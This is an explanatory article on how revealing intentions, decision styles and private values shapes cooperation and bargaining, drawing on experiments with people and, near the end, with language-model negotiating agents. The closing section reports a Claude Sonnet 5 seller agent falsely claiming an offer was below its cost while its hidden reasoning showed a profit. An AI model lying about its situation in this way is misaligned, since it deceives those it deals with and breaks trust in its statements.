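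Rand and colleagues estimated which mix of 17 strategies best fitted people's choices, assuming that each person followed one strategy with occasional slips. With verified intentions, 77% of players at the lower benefit and 69% at the higher one ignored outcomes, either responding only to intentions or doing the same thing whatever happened. At the lower benefit, the most common strategies were intention-based versions of Grim (26%) and tit-for-tat (20%), while 18% of players always defected. At the higher benefit, players were more patient, and many waited for two or three intended defections in a row before retaliating. When a counterpart's choice and its outcome differed, the player's next choice matched the counterpart's choice 82% of the time.

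Some players did care about outcomes, in ways that depended on the stakes. At a benefit of 3, about 15% were punitive. They counted an accidental defection against their counterpart but gave no credit for accidental cooperation. They may have disliked ending up with less than the other player, or feared that a counterpart whose move had misfired would expect retaliation and defect first, but Rand and colleagues could not tell which. At a benefit of 8, about 19% were tolerant instead, and forgave an attempted defection if it resulted in cooperation.

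Verified intentions also made the game simpler to play. When intentions were hidden, only 43% of cooperative strategies depended on at most the previous round, because players had to look for a pattern over several rounds to tell an error from a deliberate defection. With verified intentions, the share was 74% at the lower benefit and 81% at the higher, about the same as in games without errors. They also made cooperation profitable at the lower benefit. When intentions were hidden, always defecting earned more than any other strategy, an estimated 3.7 points. When intentions were verified, always defecting earned 4.1 points and the best intention-based strategies earned 5.5.

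People give intentions less weight in some settings. Rand and colleagues cite an earlier one-off game in which 59% of players rewarded a counterpart whose intention and outcome were both good, but only 28% did so when the intention was good and the outcome bad. A selfish player has no reason to reward anyone in a one-off game, whereas in a repeated game a good intention helps predict what the counterpart will do next. The description of the error also affects how intentional an outcome seems. In a follow-up with 96 people online, some read that the computer might change a player's choice, and others that each option was a lottery with the same odds. The lottery group rated a bad outcome after a good choice as more intentional (3.3 compared with 2.3 on a seven-point scale).

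### When players can only say what they intended

Outside a laboratory, a computer can rarely certify what somebody meant to do, but people can usually explain themselves afterwards. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested whether such explanations work as well as verified intentions. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played with the same continuation probability and error rate. Cooperating again meant giving up 2 points, but the counterpart gained either 3 or 4. In half of the sessions, each player had to send either "I chose A" (cooperation) or "I chose B" every round. The message always arrived intact, together with the actual outcome, after both players had made their choices, so it served as an excuse or a confession and could affect only later rounds.

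| Share choosing to cooperate | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit 3, first round** | 39% | 28% |
| **Benefit 3, all rounds** | 25% | 21% |
| **Benefit 4, first round** | 47% | 60% |
| **Benefit 4, all rounds** | 33% | 44% |

At a benefit of 4, messages raised cooperation significantly, both overall and in the first round. At a benefit of 3, messages did not appear to help. Arechar and colleagues say in their summary that communication reduced overall cooperation in this case, but the drop of 4 points could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The drop in the first round only approaches significance (p = 0.06).

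Most messages were true, 68% at the lower benefit and 78% at the higher. In nearly every lie, a player who had chosen to defect claimed to have cooperated. Almost all players lied at least once (98% and 92%), but more than half lied at most 30% of the time. Players were least honest about their first defection in a game, which slightly under half admitted. They admitted later defections more often, especially when the other player had just defected and admitted it. By then they had little trust left to protect, and many were probably defecting to punish the other player, which works better if that player knows it is a punishment.

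Defectors were equally honest at both benefits, admitting about 60% of their defections. But excuses were much less likely to be true at the lower benefit, because fewer players chose to cooperate. At a benefit of 3, players chose to cooperate and said so in 20% of cases. One in eight of those choices misfired, so true excuses made up 2.5% of all cases. In another 32% of cases, players chose to defect but claimed to have cooperated. Seven in eight of those choices came out as defections, so false excuses made up 28% of all cases. When a player said "I chose A" after a defection, the claim was therefore true only 8% of the time, compared with 24% at a benefit of 4.

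Players seem to have sensed this. After a counterpart defected with an excuse, they cooperated and said so 33% of the time at the higher benefit and 14% at the lower. These rates rose to 52% and 31% if the counterpart had cooperated and said so one round earlier, and fell to 16% and 7% after two excuses in a row. When a counterpart's message and move disagreed, the next choice matched the message only 34% of the time, compared with 82% for verified intentions.

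In the working-paper version of *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) examined how believing an excuse affected earnings, using games with the higher benefit in which the counterpart opened with a defection and an excuse. Players who always opened with honest cooperation earned 1.28 points a round if the excuse was true, compared with 0.98 for most other players. If the excuse was a lie, they earned 0.19, compared with 0.37. These averages come from only 20 true excuses and 33 false ones in the honest players' games, but they show how trust could raise earnings overall even though liars exploited it.

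At the higher benefit, people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned more than everyone else (0.95 points a round compared with 0.85). At the lower benefit, people who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned the most (0.43 compared with 0.24). Even so, an estimated 41% of players at the lower benefit always defected and always admitted it, twice as many as always defected and lied. Either they disliked lying or they never discovered that lying earned more.

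Arechar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the players' incentives. At a benefit of 4, cooperation can be worthwhile for selfish players, but only if they are fairly confident in each other. By the calculation above, a player choosing between Grim and always defecting needs to be 57% sure that the counterpart will play Grim, and without messages only 47% of opening choices were cooperative. Mostly honest messages can raise confidence enough to close that gap. At a benefit of 3, no amount of confidence makes Grim worthwhile while intentions stay hidden, so a player has little selfish reason to send "I chose A" honestly or to believe it.

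This explains why messages failed at the lower benefit, but not why they might do harm. Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages made players suspicious of one another. If players had become suspicious because others lied to them, the gap between the groups should have widened as they played more games, but it was there from the start and did not grow. Perhaps some players saw immediately that a ready-made excuse makes defecting safer. The gap may also be due to sampling error.

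### How far the two experiments can be compared

When the benefit was 3, the studies used the same payoffs, error rate and continuation probability. Verified intentions raised overall cooperation by 28 points, while announced intentions lowered it by 4. Theory predicts a difference of this kind, because at that benefit cooperation is in selfish players' interest only when intentions are verified. But no study randomly assigned people from the same group to announced or verified intentions, and the studies differed in other ways.

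The Harvard players were more cooperative to begin with. With hidden intentions and a benefit of 3, they cooperated in 54% of first rounds, compared with 39% in Nottingham. Rand and colleagues also reported only the last four games, after players had gained experience, while Arechar and colleagues used every game. The higher benefit also differed (8 in one study and 4 in the other), so the gains there of 16 and 11 points are weak evidence on whether seeing an intention is better than hearing about it.

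Players also had to send a message, and they could not apologize, propose a plan or use their own words. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, printed promises had much less effect than handwritten ones. The comparison therefore sets verification against a weak form of communication, which may explain some of the difference between verified and announced intentions.

### Announcements and records in groups

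If counterparts can't verify an intention, they might still check announcements against past behavior. Researchers have tried this in the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. In the version that Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, describe, each of four players receives 10 experimental dollars and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player earns

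10 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

Each dollar contributed costs the giver 60 cents and raises the group's total earnings by 60 cents. Each player earns $16 if all four contribute everything and $10 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns $22 and the others earn $12 each. Contributions usually start at around half of what players have and fall as the game is repeated.

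In *Liar, Liar*, Wilson and Sell (1997) studied groups in which players could announce a contribution before each decision and could get information about what the others had done in the past. Combining announcements with more information about past behavior reduced contributions, although both ought to help. They called the results discouraging and concluded that distrust develops quickly in a group.

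That seems to conflict with Landes and colleagues' stag hunts, where a good record made a partner's glance more persuasive. The difference is probably what the records showed. A record makes people who keep their word more credible, but many people in a public goods game don't keep theirs, and the record exposes them. Group members also can't retaliate against a liar without hurting honest members, because their only option is to contribute less. That gives the honest members a reason to withdraw too.

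Bochet and Putterman found more mixed results. Their players sat in groups of four for ten rounds and could revise their announced numbers for up to 90 seconds before each decision. Average contributions were no higher than without announcements, but results varied more between groups. Some groups cooperated more than the best groups that couldn't communicate. In others, players used false announcements to exploit the rest, and these groups did worse than the worst groups that couldn't communicate. In further sessions, players could follow their number with a ready-made promise to contribute a stated amount. This raised contributions and earnings significantly only when players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings. Typed conversation in a chat room, by contrast, worked almost as well as meeting face to face.

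### Agreeing on a plan before play starts

A free conversation before a repeated game can settle what both players will do from the beginning, which a message about the last round can't do. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, asked when such a conversation should be enough. In his experiment, 132 students in Potsdam played repeated dilemmas in which actions never misfired and each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another. Each player earned 90 points a round if both cooperated and 80 if both defected. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 100, and the cooperator earned either 70 or 0. Some pairs could chat for a minute before each game.

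In Andres's model, as in the calculation for Ana above, players choose between Grim and always defecting. Over four rounds, the average length of a game, two Grim players earn 360 points each and two defectors earn 320 each. When a defector meets a Grim player, the defector earns 340. The Grim player earns 310 if an exploited cooperator gets 70 points in a round, or 240 if an exploited cooperator gets 0. Grim is then the better choice if the player is at least 33% confident that the counterpart will play Grim when an exploited cooperator gets 70, and at least 80% confident when an exploited cooperator gets 0.

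| Exploited cooperator earns | Confidence needed | Chat | Stated confidence, first game | Stated confidence, last game | First-round cooperation, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | 33% | no | 55% | 41% | 51% |
| **70** | 33% | yes | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| **0** | 80% | no | 35% | 16% | 22% |
| **0** | 80% | yes | 85% | 69% | 78% |

The conversations raised confidence in both versions, but they did not remove the fear of exploitation. In the last game, everyone who had chatted cooperated when the payoff for cooperating with a defector was 70, but only 70% did when that payoff was 0. The difference would not have mattered to players who were certain that their partners would cooperate. Players were less confident and cooperated less in later games after chats that mentioned risk, trust and the option of defecting than after chats in which they simply agreed to cooperate.

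The model predicts the order of the four groups better than it predicts individuals. About half of the players who couldn't chat defected when exploitation paid 70, although their average confidence was above the threshold. The model also doesn't predict how much confidence a given conversation will produce. Andres suggests assuming about 90%, a figure he chose because it fits the data.

Agreements to cooperate come under more strain when errors can occur. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (2024), Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler let 144 students in Konstanz chat for two minutes before each game. The public report of each player's move was wrong one time in five. In one condition, errors in the two players' reports were independent. In the other, the reports always matched when both players had made the same choice, even if both reports were wrong. Differing reports therefore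 proved that only one player had defected, and two cooperators could never wrongly accuse each other.

Proof of this kind didn't increase average cooperation in the last three games, which was 78% with proof and 79% without it. Cooperation also fell faster over the first five rounds when proof was available (by 19 points compared with 9). Proof should have helped, because with a continuation probability of 0.8 it made cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Cooperation was not quite worthwhile for them when errors were separate.

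This happened because certainty removed the doubt that had let defectors go unpunished, although it also protected cooperators from false suspicion. When a player had cooperated and the reports showed only the counterpart defecting, the player cooperated again 79% of the time if errors were separate, but only 33% of the time if the reports proved the defection. An estimated 76% of players always cooperated when errors were separate. With proof, the most common strategy, at 40%, was to stop cooperating permanently as soon as the reports differed.

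Revealing intentions could do little to reduce suspicion among the players in Konstanz, because most of them already gave their counterparts the benefit of the doubt. Bao and colleagues think the conversation may have made these players care about each other. The players in Rand and colleagues' experiment never talked, and 29% of them always defected when intentions were hidden and the benefit was lower, so verified intentions had far more room to raise cooperation. Talking does not reliably make players this patient, however. In an earlier noisy game by Dvorak and Fehrler, players who had chatted beforehand also started out highly cooperative, but their cooperation then fell substantially from round to round.

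## Watching how a person decides

Even a verified intention covers only one decision. If Ben sees that Ana means to help him today, he still doesn't know whether she would help if it took ten times the effort. The way she decides may give him a clue. If she agrees to help him move house before asking how many stairs there are, she will probably turn up whatever the answer, but if she asks first, she may be willing to help only if there are few.

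### The envelope game

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, turned this intuition into a repeated game. Each round has four steps:

1. A sealed envelope arrives, containing the amount Ana would earn by defecting in this round. The amount is either low or high.
2. Ana chooses whether to open it.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Ben, who has seen both of her choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there may be another round.

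Suppose cooperation earns each of them 2 points per round. The temptation is 4 points in 80% of rounds and 20 points in the rest, and Ben loses 10 points from a defection. After each round, the chance of another is 80%, so a relationship that neither breaks lasts five rounds on average and is worth 10 points to each.

If Ana opens every envelope, she will turn down 4 points to keep a relationship worth 10, but she won't turn down 20. Ben therefore gains 2 points in 80% of rounds and loses 10 in the others, so he loses an average of 0.4 points a round. He does better by leaving her, even if she has cooperated so far.

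If Ana never opens the envelope, she can't save her defections for the rounds with 20 points inside. Suppose Ben leaves as soon as she either looks or defects. Since looking would end the relationship anyway, she might as well take whatever is in the envelope, which is 7.2 points on average. Leaving the envelope shut and cooperating is worth 10, so she does that, and Ben has no reason to leave. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this an equilibrium. In general, it requires

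a/(1 − w) ≥ p × low temptation + (1 − p) × high temptation,

where a is Ana's payoff from cooperating in one round, w is the chance of another round and p is the chance that the temptation is low. If Ana looks, cooperation requires a/(1 − w) to be at least as large as the high temptation itself. Not looking helps because only the average temptation then matters. With the other numbers unchanged, the size of the high temptation determines whether they can cooperate.

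| High temptation | Can they cooperate if Ana looks? | Can they cooperate if she doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10 points** | yes | yes |
| **10 to 34 points** | no | yes |
| **More than 34 points** | no | no |

Ben has no reason to mind her looking if the temptation is too small to sway her or if her defections do him little harm. If he lost 5 points from each defection instead of 10, he would gain 0.6 points a round even with a partner who defected whenever the temptation was large. This may be why people tolerate calculation more readily in a business partner than in a close friend.

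Ana would prefer to look if Ben allowed it, since she could then earn 15.6 points on average. She gives that up in return for his trust. But they may never reach this arrangement, because if Ben always leaves after one round, Ana may as well defect, and if she always defects, he is right to leave.

Hoffman and colleagues show that even a small chance of Ana looking makes it worthwhile for Ben to keep checking. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from thousands of random mixtures of strategies. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, although the simulated players did not reason about the game. This cooperation lasted only where enough partners left people who looked. In the example above, 56% of partners would have to do so.

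The model assumes that Ana can't look secretly. This is easy to ensure with a sealed envelope but harder with a person's thoughts or a language model's reasoning. Hoffman and colleagues argue that people often reveal that they have looked through the questions they ask or the time they take.

### Checking the price of helping

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people avoid calculating when others can see them do it. In each of two experiments, a decider first chose whether to pay to help somebody. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to the decider. The experimenters tripled this money, and the decider chose how much to return. In the first experiment, deciders could check the exact cost before choosing whether to help. In the second, the researchers measured how long deciders thought after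 seeing the cost. All observers learned whether the decider had helped, and some also learned whether the decider had checked the cost or how long the decider had thought.

In both experiments, deciders calculated less when observers could see the process. In the first, they were less likely to check the cost of helping, and in the second, they decided to help more quickly. Observers trusted people more if they had helped without checking or hesitating, and those people were in fact more trustworthy.

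In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the first experiment online with about 1,300 pairs of people in Britain. Deciders had 10 pence and knew that helping would cost them between nothing and all of it. In fact, helping always cost 5 pence and gave 15 pence to the recipient, who had supposedly lost money to a cheat. About 84% of deciders helped.

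| | Did not check the cost | Checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciders whose process was hidden** | 22% | 78% |
| **Deciders whose process was visible** | 31% | 69% |
| **Share of their money that observers entrusted to helpers** | 63% | 61% |
| **Share of the tripled money that helpers returned** | 49% | 44% |

Visibility clearly reduced checking, and helpers who hadn't checked returned significantly more. But observers hardly responded to this difference. The gap in trust was not significant overall, though among the observers who best understood the instructions it widened to 68% against 63% and became significant.

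Observers didn't lose much by ignoring whether a helper had checked. For each penny they sent, they could expect back about 1.46 pence from a helper who hadn't checked and 1.31 from one who had, so an observer who cared only about average earnings should have sent everything in both cases.

Being watched also changed how people decided, which was what observers were trying to learn from. If being visible stopped some people from checking and made nobody start, nearly a third of the visible non-checkers (9 of every 31) would have checked in private. Engeler and Raihani combined hidden and visible deciders when they compared how much helpers returned, so the 49% may overstate how much non-checkers return when they know they are being watched.

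In the envelope game, this kind of performance would do no harm. Ana can't respond to a temptation she hasn't seen, whatever her reason for not looking, and Ben watches her again in the next round. The observers in these experiments saw one decision and then had to trust the same person with a different one, so the decider's choice not to check was useful to them only if it revealed something lasting about that person.

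What observers can learn from a person's calculation also depends on the choice. Engeler and Raihani ran a version in which deciders could pay to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim. Visibility again reduced checking, from 67% to 54%, but observers did not trust punishers more when they hadn't checked, and punishers who hadn't checked were not significantly more trustworthy. Punishment is harmful, so a punisher's motives are harder to read.

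Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, even though the new sample was larger (1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original). One failed replication doesn't refute the paper's other results, and Engeler and Raihani did reproduce the effect of visibility on checking. But the effect of not checking on observers' trust looks small at best.

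### What hesitation reveals

The time a person takes to decide is a less precise clue than an opened envelope, because people can hesitate for many reasons, but observers still draw conclusions from it. *Decision time as information in judgment and choice* (2014) found that people treat a slow decision as a sign of doubt, both in several experiments and in data from the television show *The Voice*. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet immediately than of people who hesitated first.

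That doesn't mean Ben can make Ana more cooperative by hurrying her. *Registered Replication Report* repeated a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, which had suggested that time pressure increases cooperation. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those who had to decide quickly contributed about 10 percentage points more than those who had to wait. But people who manage to answer in time may differ from those who don't. The results for all participants suggested that this selection produced the gap and that time pressure itself had no effect.

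A fast decision may identify someone who was already inclined to cooperate. In Engeler and Raihani's timing experiment, which covered only punishment, deciders acted about 8% faster when observers could see their times. But fast punishers were no more trustworthy than slow ones, and observers didn't trust them more.

### Knowing how well a counterpart reasons

An observer may also learn how capable the decider is. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied how this knowledge affected 100 people in Germany who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Before the games, everyone took a Raven test, which uses 36 visual puzzles to measure reasoning ability. In half of the design, players then saw their own score and a narrow range containing their partner's score. In the other half, they saw neither. Partners always had different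 scores, and players changed partners after each game.

Disclosure reduced cooperation in the first round of a game by about 12 percentage points, and by more when the two players' scores were far apart. The drop was clearest among players who knew they had the higher score. Lower scorers also cooperated somewhat less in first rounds, but estimates of their strategies over whole games suggested that they had become more cooperative.

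The payoffs offer some evidence on why the higher scorers held back. Each player earned 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Games lasted four rounds on average. Suppose, as in the noisy games, that Ana and Ben each either play Grim (cooperating until somebody defects) or always defect, and that Ana gives probability p to Ben playing Grim. Grim is at least as good for her when

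192p + 87(1 − p) ≥ 125p + 100(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 13/80, or about 16%.

Cooperating therefore required very little confidence in the partner. Players also had little to gain by exploiting someone who cooperated whatever happened, since always defecting would earn 200 points instead of 192. A player lost 13 points in a round by being the only cooperator but gained only 2 by being the only defector, so fear is a more plausible motive for defecting than greed.

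Lambrecht and colleagues also conclude that higher scorers trusted weaker players less. In the first half of the session, higher scorers who knew their partner had a lower score relied less on unconditional cooperation and Grim, and more on tit-for-tat, which allows cooperation to resume after a defection. This change makes sense if they expected their partners to make mistakes.

Their caution hurt the weaker players. In first rounds, lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less with disclosure, while higher scorers' earnings did not differ significantly. The researchers ran only six sessions of this game, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

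They also had 330 other people play the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. If they coordinated, one earned 48 points and the other 25, and if they failed, both earned nothing. With scores disclosed, higher scorers insisted on their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often. Coordination suffered, so they did not get that outcome more often, but lower scorers got theirs less often. When the less favored player's payoff was only 12 points, higher scorers became more willing to concede, and disclosure no longer significantly disrupted coordination. Lambrecht and colleagues suspect that higher scorers expected more resistance from partners who would get so little by conceding.

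### A slow refusal in bargaining

Hesitation can be much more directly useful to the other side in bargaining, where it may reveal how much a buyer would pay. People take longer to decide when their options are close in value. Suppose a seller asks $40 for an item that one buyer values at $50 and another at $60, and both refuse, hoping for a lower price. The second buyer is turning down a larger gain, so she will usually take longer to refuse. A seller who notices this might next ask the slower buyer for $30 and the faster one for $20.

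Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, worked out how much this could matter. In their model, the seller makes at most two offers, and delay reduces the gains from a second-round sale by 20%. Only the buyer knows her valuation, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The table gives the model's predicted prices and both sides' average earnings across all buyers, leaving out the small cost to buyers of taking time to think.

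| | First price | Price after a fast refusal | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller can't see decision times** | $45.00 | $37.50 | $22.50 | $16.30 |
| **Seller sees them, buyers can't disguise them** | $62.50 | $31.30 | $31.30 | $10.90 |
| **Seller sees them, all buyers answer fast** | $41.40 | $34.10 | $22.50 | $17.40 |

In the top row, the second price is the same whether the refusal was fast or slow. In the middle row, a slow refusal would lead to a price of $81.30, so buyers who value the item at more than the first price accept at once. The seller gains $8.80 and the buyer loses $5.40. Their combined earnings rise, partly because there are more sales, but the buyer would rather keep her hesitation private. If every buyer answers quickly, as in the bottom row, the seller learns nothing from their speed and loses the advantage.

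Unlike a lie in cheap talk, however, disguising hesitation has a direct downside, because a buyer who hurries is more likely to accept a bad price or refuse a good one.

Konovalov and Krajbich tested these ideas on students at Ohio State University. In one experiment, 66 students first bargained without seeing decision times. Then, acting as sellers, they chose second prices for buyers who had refused in the earlier round, and the screen showed how long each buyer had taken to refuse. The students reduced their prices less after a slow refusal, even though nobody had told them what it meant.

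In the other experiment, 90 students bargained in pairs, both with and without the seller seeing the buyer's decision in real time. Those who began with hidden decision times were then told, in a one-line change to the instructions, that sellers would see decisions as buyers made them. Buyers began refusing faster, and sellers used the timing to set prices. But buyers still took longer to refuse offers that would have earned them more, so refusing faster only partly hid how much an offer was worth to them.

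Students who could see decision times from the start made little use of them. They may not have noticed the timing until a rule change drew attention to it. In a separate survey, nearly half of respondents said they pay attention to response times when they bargain. Experience doesn't seem to stop people from revealing information through their response times. Konovalov and Krajbich cite data from millions of eBay negotiations in which sellers were quicker to accept high offers than low ones, and quicker to refuse low offers than high ones.

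When the observer and the decider aren't competing, the same information can help the observer without harming the decider. *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information* studied people who took turns guessing the answer to a question, each with a private clue and a view of earlier guesses. In this setting, a few early mistakes can lead everyone else to ignore their own clues and copy the wrong answer. When participants could also see how long earlier guesses had taken, they were more likely to break away from a mistaken majority, because a hesitant guess was weaker evidence than a confident one.

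## Revealing values and limits in bargaining

A slow refusal gives a seller only a hint of what a buyer would pay, but bargainers can also directly reveal their reservation value, the worst price or terms they would accept. Suppose Ana is selling a bicycle and won't take less than $40, which we can treat as her cost, while Ben would pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the sale creates a total gain of $40 however they divide it.

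Ana can use knowledge of Ben's limit for value discovery, which means finding a trade that benefits both. If she opens at $95 and he opens at $30, they may each decide that no deal is possible and leave, missing a combined gain of $40. If she knew his limit, she would keep negotiating. But she can also use that knowledge for value capture, which means claiming more of the gain. She can ask for $79, and Ben still does slightly better by paying than by walking away.

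One common measure of how well a deal serves both sides multiplies their gains together, following the mathematician John Nash. For a price p, a seller's cost c and a buyer's value v, the normalized Nash score is

4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

| Price | Ana gains | Ben gains | Total gain | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$50** | $10 | $30 | $40 | 0.75 |
| **$60** | $20 | $20 | $40 | 1 |
| **$75** | $35 | $5 | $40 | 0.44 |
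| **$79** | $39 | $1 | $40 | 0.10 |
| **No deal** | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |

A low average score can therefore mean that many negotiations failed or that the deals were lopsided, and only failed negotiations reduce the total gain.

Someone deciding alone can't lose from extra information, because they can ignore it. But Ben can lose when Ana learns something about him, and both can end up worse off if they both learn more.

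### People who know each other's prizes

In a 1975 study, Nydegger and Owen asked ten pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. Both players knew both values. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents. An even split of the chips would have earned each pair 90 cents in total instead of 80, so they gave up money to earn equal amounts.

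In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) tested what happens when bargainers don't know each other's payoffs. Their players divided lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning a personal cash prize, and won nothing if they couldn't agree. They typed messages to an anonymous partner from separate computer terminals. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) report the average number of extra tickets that went to the player with the smaller prize.

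| Prizes | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|
| **$1.25 and $3.75** | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| **$1.25 and $3.75, larger-prize player limited to 60 tickets** | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly. Players who knew both prizes moved most of the way towards equal expected winnings, which would have required 75 tickets for the player with the smaller prize and 25 for the other. If the pairs handed out all their tickets, disclosure raised the expected winnings of the player with the smaller prize from about $0.61 to $0.84 and lowered the other player's from $1.92 to $1.23. This made their expected winnings more equal but reduced the pair's total from about $2.53 to $2.07.

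A follow-up experiment in 1981 expressed the prizes in chips with a cash value. Players who knew how many chips their counterpart could win, but not what the chips were worth, went back to splitting the tickets evenly. The chip counts gave them the same opportunities to argue for a larger share as the cash values had. So players seem to have pressed for equality, and conceded it, only when it was measured in something both cared about.

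Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. One player could win $20 and the other $5, and the experimenters told both amounts to neither player, one player or both. According to the summary in Roth and Schoumaker (1982), *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. The $20 player's knowledge made much less difference, which makes sense, since a player with a large prize has no reason to bring it up.

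Half of the pairs also knew exactly who had been told what, and the rest knew only that their counterpart might have seen their prize. Disagreements were more common in the second group. Roth and Schoumaker's explanation is that information changes what bargainers expect each other to accept. If somebody has won 80% of the money in every previous negotiation and everyone knows it, demanding more than 20% from them is risky. In their own experiment, bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs. Players' expectations are more likely to conflict when they aren't sure what the other side knows.

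### Ten language models in three markets

The students used what they knew partly to argue for equality, but AI agents that bargain for somebody are usually told to get a good price. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents use true information about each other. They instructed ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to maximize their own gain, and in the main experiments each model played against copies of itself.

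The agents traded resources, haggled over a single item or took part in an auction. With the least disclosure, each agent knew only its own values or costs and public facts such as who owned what. Coarse and full disclosure added the following information.

| Market | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Trading resources** | which resources the counterpart values more | how much the counterpart values each |
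| **Selling one item** | that some price would benefit both | the seller's cost and the buyer's value |
| **Auction** | the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | every value and cost |

The next table compares results under coarse and full disclosure for six of the models. Trade and auction results are percentages of the largest possible total gain, and single-item results are Nash scores with a limit of six messages.

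| | Trading resources | Selling one item | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 97.7% to 90.8% | 0.71 to 0.83 | fell |
| **GPT-5.1** | 97.2% to 88.4% | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9% to 91.0% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 68.9% to 79.0% | rose | fell |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.1% to 85.6% | rose | 93.6% to 92.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | fell | rose | 94.6% to 64.1% |
| **Grok 4.7** | fell | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4% to 62.1% |

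No model in the table gained from full disclosure in all three markets, and GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 lost in all three. Erdogan and colleagues ran each negotiation once and set the models to low reasoning effort, so small differences deserve little weight. The reasons for the larger differences vary by market.

### Why a ranking can work better than exact values

Suppose Ana has three boxes of apples and one of nuts, and Ben has one box of apples and three of nuts. A box of apples is worth 45 to Ana and 95 to Ben, and a box of nuts is worth 55 to Ana and 5 to Ben. These values come from one of Erdogan and colleagues' markets.

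| Trade | Ana gains | Ben gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three apples for three nuts** | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| **One apple for three nuts** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If Ana knows only that Ben prefers apples, she can be sure that he gains from swapping nuts for apples box for box, but she can't be sure about an uneven trade. If a box of apples were worth 55 to him and a box of nuts 45, giving up three boxes of nuts for one of apples would leave him 80 worse off. The best trade she can safely propose is three for three, which is also the best trade for the pair.

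Suppose Ben has offered three for three and his trading partner answers with one for three. Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer, because it raises her gain while lowering both his gain and the total. From his ranking alone, she could find the best trade but not how far she could push him. If she knows his exact values, she can see that he would still gain 80 from the uneven trade.

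In the 30 markets where the second agent had more room to extract, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with coarse disclosure and 1.50 with full disclosure. The second agent's share of the possible gain rose by 11.1 percentage points, but the first agent's fell by 22.5. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the second agent also gained less than the first agent lost.

But extractive counteroffers don't always lower the final result. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with full disclosure, yet its total gains rose. Claude Sonnet 5 made them at both disclosure levels, and both of its agents ended up better off with full disclosure. Luna and Sonnet had achieved only about 70% of the possible gain with coarse disclosure, so better proposals could make up for harder bargaining. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already close to 100% and had little room to improve.

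Exact values should then become more useful as good trades become harder to find. Erdogan and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of resources from two to ten. Full disclosure now gave better results than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. The larger markets also offered different opportunities for extraction, so complexity may not explain the whole change.

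Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When the limit rose from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points with the least disclosure and only 2.8 with full disclosure. But agents' claims about themselves are unverified and can be false. In one negotiation over a single item, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated the profit in its hidden reasoning. The buyer raised its offer to 26, close to its limit of 26.6, but the seller refused that too, so both lost a profitable deal.

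### More deals on worse terms

When the agents haggled over a single item, every deal in a given market created the same total gain, so disclosing exact values could help only by making agreement more likely, which it often did. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1's agents agreed in 70% of negotiations with coarse disclosure and 93% with full disclosure, but the average Nash score among their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With a limit of six, Grok 4.7's agents agreed in 80% of negotiations with coarse disclosure and 100% with full disclosure, but the average score among their agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

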